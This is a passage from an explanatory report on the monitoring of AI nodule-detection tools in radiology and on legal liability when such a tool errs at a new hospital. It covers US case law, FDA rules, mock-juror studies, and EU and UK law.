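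There is also the practical objection that a radiologist cannot detect a site-wide shift from single cases. Suppose four radiologists share B's 40 daily scans equally, and B's scanner lowers the tool's scores so that its sensitivity is 76% instead of 90%. In four weeks, each radiologist would read 200 scans, of which about 20 show a nodule. Even a radiologist who found every nodule would see the tool miss only about five of them, instead of the expected two.

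| Invented hospital B, four weeks | One radiologist | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a nodule | 20 | 80 |
| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 2 | 8 |
| Expected misses at 76% sensitivity | 5 | 19 |
| Misses that would raise an alarm | 5 or more | 14 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | 4% | 3% |
| Chance of an alarm at 76% sensitivity | 54% | 94% |

A radiologist who carefully counted the misses would have only slightly better than an even chance of noticing the change within a month. Few would keep count, and each miss would look like an ordinary hard case. The combined log would show the problem almost every time. Registries pool records in the same way on a larger scale. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, the American College of Radiology's monitoring programme can help radiologists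 tell whether a change in performance is tied to a specific scanner or a new protocol.

The mammography experiment with planted wrong suggestions showed that people often read less carefully with a tool than without one. Even under the simple rule, then, the shift can harm patients, because a radiologist who reads every scan in full may still overlook nodules that the tool misses. Hiding the tool's marks until the radiologist has recorded a finding reduces this risk, but the hospital, not the radiologist, decides whether to hide them.

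Radiologists can report anything odd they notice, and a single scan can expose a gross fault, such as marks on the wrong patient's images, long before any chart does. B can reasonably expect its radiologists to answer for the reports they sign, to record when they disagree with the tool, and to use their power to stop it when something looks badly wrong. The governance group has to answer for the miss rate across the hospital, because it receives the combined log and can change the threshold, the kernel or the tool.

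## Legal duties and liability when the tool errs at the new site

Suppose the invented hospital B had ignored the warning from its pilot and kept using the tool on sharp-kernel scans. One of the 200 pilot patients, a woman of 62, had a 9 mm nodule. The tool didn't mark the nodule but labelled the scan low-confidence. The radiologist read the scan in full, also missed the nodule and reported clear lungs. Nobody arranged a second reading. Eleven months later, her doctors found lung cancer that had spread.

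A patient harmed by a diagnostic error could sue the radiologist, either hospital or the tool's maker. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say courts have set few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases, and in the United States the rules vary by state.

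### What the patient must prove

Most of an injured patient's claims would be for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to JSH's *Medical Liability* (2025), a law firm's guide to Arizona law, a malpractice claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury that the breach caused, and damages. In a product liability claim, the patient would have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

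| Defendant | The patient's argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A reasonably careful radiologist would have reported the nodule | Experts may disagree on whether it was visible in a grainy image |
| Hospital B | B used the tool without a local test and ignored its low-confidence results | A second reader might have missed the nodule too |
| Hospital A | B relied on A's advice about the tool | A never treated her and may have promised nothing |
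| The maker | The tool was unsafe with sharp kernels, or the maker gave no warning | The contract may leave every diagnosis to the clinicians |

Causation could be the hardest part of a claim to prove. In the earlier invented example, B's scanner lowers every score by 0.20, and the tool flags 76 of 100 nodules instead of 90. It would have flagged 14 of the 24 it misses if the scores hadn't changed. The chance that the change explains a given miss is 14 in 24, or 58%, just above the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". But the radiologist would also have had to act on the mark. If radiologists act on 80% of correct marks, the chance that the change affected the diagnosis falls to 47%. The claim could then fail, unless the state allows compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

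B may get better evidence from her own scan than from these averages. If the scanner still holds the raw data, staff can reconstruct the scan with a smoother kernel and see whether the tool then marks the nodule. Scanners often keep raw data only briefly, so B should save it as soon as it learns of a serious miss.

False alarms can lead to claims as well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a review of AI for blood clots in cancer patients, gives the example of a false alert that leads doctors to prescribe an unnecessary blood thinner, which can cause bleeding.

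### The radiologist and hospital B

The radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty of care. Most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The radiologist could not defeat the claim just by pointing out that the tool had missed the nodule too.

Hospital B could be liable for the radiologist's mistake or for its own. An employer is generally liable for the negligence of its employees but not for that of independent contractors. If the radiologist works for an outside group, the patient may have to show that B itself was negligent.

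Many states recognise a claim against the hospital itself, often called corporate negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital must keep its equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practise there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. These duties apply fairly well to an AI tool. The patient also has to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem. The patient's lawyers would therefore ask for the log from the pilot and the governance group's minutes, although state laws shield some internal quality reviews.

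### Hospital A

Hospital A may be liable even though it never treated the patient. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), the Arizona Supreme Court held that a radiologist owed reasonable care to a woman who was not formally his patient. Christine Stanley, a nurse, had a chest X-ray for a job application. The radiologist reported a small nodule to the X-ray company that had hired him, and the company passed the report to the prospective employer, which apparently never told her. About ten months later, she learned that she had lung cancer, and she sued over the lost opportunity to treat it. The court left a jury to decide whether the radiologist had breached his duty.

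The court drew support from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US common law. Under the *Restatement*, someone who provides a service to one party can also owe a duty of care to a third person whose protection depends on it. The provider can be liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if harm results because someone relied on the service.

The patient could use this argument if A's panel lead had approved B's test method, or if a specialist at A had done the second reading. Her claim would be much weaker if A had only shared its archive and mentioned that its radiologists liked the tool. Courts do not seem to have decided whether a hospital that recommends an AI tool owes a duty to another hospital's patients.

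### The maker

The patient could argue that the tool's design was defective because it accepted sharp-kernel scans it could not read reliably, or that the maker should have warned users about this limitation. US courts have differed on whether software counts as a product, so she might have to prove negligence instead.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) considers how the doctrine works when AI advises a clinician. If courts applied it to the diagnostic tool, the maker's warnings to clinicians would matter most. A warning that the maker sent only to hospital A, because A held the contract, might not have reached hospital B's radiologists.

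The closest US precedent favours software companies. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a widow sued over the death of her husband, who had visited a clinic that used a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of the judgment for the defendants, reversed part and returned the case to the lower court. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the developer owed no duty of care for interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because its licence left both to the clinic.

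The maker of the hypothetical tool would probably rely on a similar clause. But the clause in *Sampson* concerned who interpreted the results. The patient at B could argue that no radiologist can judge from a single scan whether the tool works with a kernel it has never been tested with, and that the maker was better placed to find out.

### What US clearance covers

FDA clearance lets a maker sell its product for the stated use, but usually does not protect the maker from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients' claims proceed against a device cleared through the 510(k) route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked many such claims against devices with premarket approval, the stricter review that applies to most Class 3 products. The hypothetical tool is a Class 2 product with 510(k) clearance, so its maker could not rely on *Riegel*.

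Using a tool outside its instructions for use is called off-label use. This could mean running the tool on children's scans when the maker tested it only on adults, or treating unmarked scans as normal when the tool is meant only to assist a full reading. US doctors may generally use a device off-label for their own patients. The American College of Radiology advises practices to make that decision deliberately and to test adult tools on suitable local data before using them on children.

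Off-label use would probably strengthen the patient's case against B and weaken her case against the maker. If the instructions exclude sharp kernels, the maker can show that it warned B. If they list no kernels, B can argue that it followed the instructions, and the patient can argue that the maker should have warned of the risk.

B also has duties to regulators. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker if they know who it is.

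A separate federal rule, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers discrimination. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A nodule tool that uses only pixels may have no such input, though some software also reads age or sex from the image header. The rule's general ban on discrimination applies either way. The government said it would consider whether a hospital had used the tool as its developer intended when judging the hospital's efforts.

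In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper creates no new duties, and a conventional nodule detector is not generative AI.

### Who is responsible for an updated or retrained tool

A maker ordinarily needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain permission in advance. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes three parts:

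1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker can then release those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change may apply everywhere or only at particular sites. For example, a plan could let the maker of the invented tool add a new scanner model or reset the threshold for B, provided the new version passes the agreed tests.

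The plan does not authorise B to retrain the tool. If B did so on its own, the maker's clearance would not cover the new version, and the maker could argue that B's changes had caused the harm. B would in effect have become a developer, and it is less clear how the FDA would treat a hospital in that position. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

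### Whether professional guidance sets the standard of care

The standard of care is what a reasonably careful professional would do in the same circumstances. The patient's lawyers might argue that the American College of Radiology's practice parameter sets that standard, and that B breached it by skipping local acceptance testing.

The American College of Radiology disagrees, stating that its parameters are educational, do not set a legal standard of care and should not be used in lawsuits over clinical decisions. It cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the College's technical standards as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging).

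The College also acknowledges a less helpful remark in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), an earlier ruling in Christine Stanley's case. The judges wrote that specialist guidelines do not by themselves establish a standard of care but help determine the duty or standard that applies. The College attributes this remark to a concurring opinion, but it appears in a footnote to the main opinion, which all three judges supported.

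The remark has little authority today because the Arizona Supreme Court vacated most of that opinion in 2004. The court upheld the radiologist's duty of care but refused to base a duty on professional rules, though it accepted that such rules "may illuminate the standard of care". A jury could therefore consider the College's advice as evidence of what careful hospitals do, but would not have to treat every departure from it as negligence.

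Lawyers already use the College's documents in this way. Radiology Today describes a case in which a radiologist arranged for an abnormal mammogram report to be mailed instead of telephoning the family doctor. Expert witnesses disagreed on whether this was negligent, and the patient's lawyer obtained the College's guidelines and standards to support the claim.

B could reply that the practice parameter is new and that small hospitals cannot follow all of it. That reply would be more convincing if B had recorded at the time why it did not follow the parameter fully, as the College suggests practitioners do when they depart substantially from its guidance.

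The standard could also shift towards using AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent if they fail to use an accurate, widely adopted tool that would have prevented an error. If B had paused the tool and its radiologists had then missed a nodule, the patient might make this argument. B would have a good answer, since nobody had shown that the tool was accurate on B's scans.

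### Whether a low-confidence flag is notice of risk

A hospital has notice of a risk when it knows or should know about it. Courts do not seem to have decided whether a low-confidence label from an AI tool gives the hospital notice.

The patient can reasonably argue that it does. In *Stanley*, the Arizona Supreme Court described the duty as reasonable conduct in light of the apparent risk, and held that professionals must use their special skill and knowledge. The label was on the screen, and a radiologist would know that the tool's confidence was lower than usual. If B's own policy required a second reading, B's failure to arrange one would strengthen the case against it. The Arizona court let jurors consider the employer's failure to follow its own policy of informing job applicants, although in that case the failure could reduce the radiologist's share of the blame.

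The radiologist and B could reply that the label does not show that there is a nodule, let alone where it is. Nobody had tested whether low confidence predicted errors at B, and 30% of the pilot scans had the label. The radiologist had also read the scan in full, as the tool's instructions required. If every low score counted as legal notice, hospitals might ask makers to hide the scores, which would remove a useful warning.

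Liability probably depends on who received the warning. One label among dozens is weak notice to a radiologist, unless hospital policy required a particular response. Sixty labels in 200 scans, when B expected about 24, are much stronger notice to the hospital because they suggest a problem with the site. If B's managers had seen that count and kept using the tool, they would struggle to argue that they could not have known about the problem.

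### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers use invented cases to study how jurors might react to AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either lung cancer or bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rate.

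| Brain bleed that the radiologist missed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found it | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors may therefore judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI result than for missing the same disease without AI.

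At B, the tool and the radiologist both missed the nodule, so the experiment suggests that the tool's result would not hurt the radiologist's defence and might help it a little. That could lead the patient's lawyers to focus on B and the tool's maker.

Error rates would also matter if the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag, because participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side with the patient. At the hypothetical hospital A, two in three flags are false alarms, which makes dismissing one easier to understand. But hospital B's radiologists can use this defence only if the hospital has measured the tool's error rate on its own scans.

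How the radiologist reads the scan can affect liability too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result visible, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI result and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The experiment did not separate the effect of the extra reading from that of the independent first opinion. Either way, B's plan to hide the tool's marks until the radiologist has recorded a finding could reduce legal risk as well as over-reliance.

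According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers worry that radiologists will order unnecessary tests because they fear disagreeing with AI.

An experiment on treatment found a smaller effect. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors judged a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

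| Average rating | Accepted standard advice from AI | Rejected standard advice from AI |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to accepting and rejecting the advice. The US results matched those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the doctors' ratings may be more relevant there than the public's.

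None of these participants heard witnesses or debated with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also did not test whether a hospital should have adopted the tool, which would be central to the case against B.

Doctors' organisations want to change how the law divides the blame. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Later in November, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA's policy is that hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. B's radiologist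 could not rely on this policy in court because it is a proposal.

### Europe and the UK

If B were in the European Union, the AI Act would classify it as a "deployer" and the maker as a "provider". Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose;
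- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Site B chooses its own kernel and dose, so the duty on input data would apply directly to its acquisition shift. The 60 low-confidence results could also trigger the duty to suspend the tool.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. The European Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules, so the duties could change again.

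The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts sooner, covering products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. A patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The old rules still cover products sold before that date, probably including the version that A has used for two years. A substantial later modification could bring the tool under the new rules.

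Retraining could move legal responsibility to the hospital. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. Under the new directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. EU device law exempts some devices that hospitals make for their own use, but not if the hospital transfers them to another legal entity. If A retrained the tool and gave it to B, a separately owned hospital, A could lose this exemption.

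Negligence claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review of the European position, notes that medicine has not yet developed a specialist standard for using AI, so the focus is on whether the doctor took due care. The review adds that doctors are not liable for a device's technical faults as such.

The UK has adopted neither of these EU laws. Under the English *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence and can also be negligent in how they organise care. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers in Great Britain liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied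 on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability.
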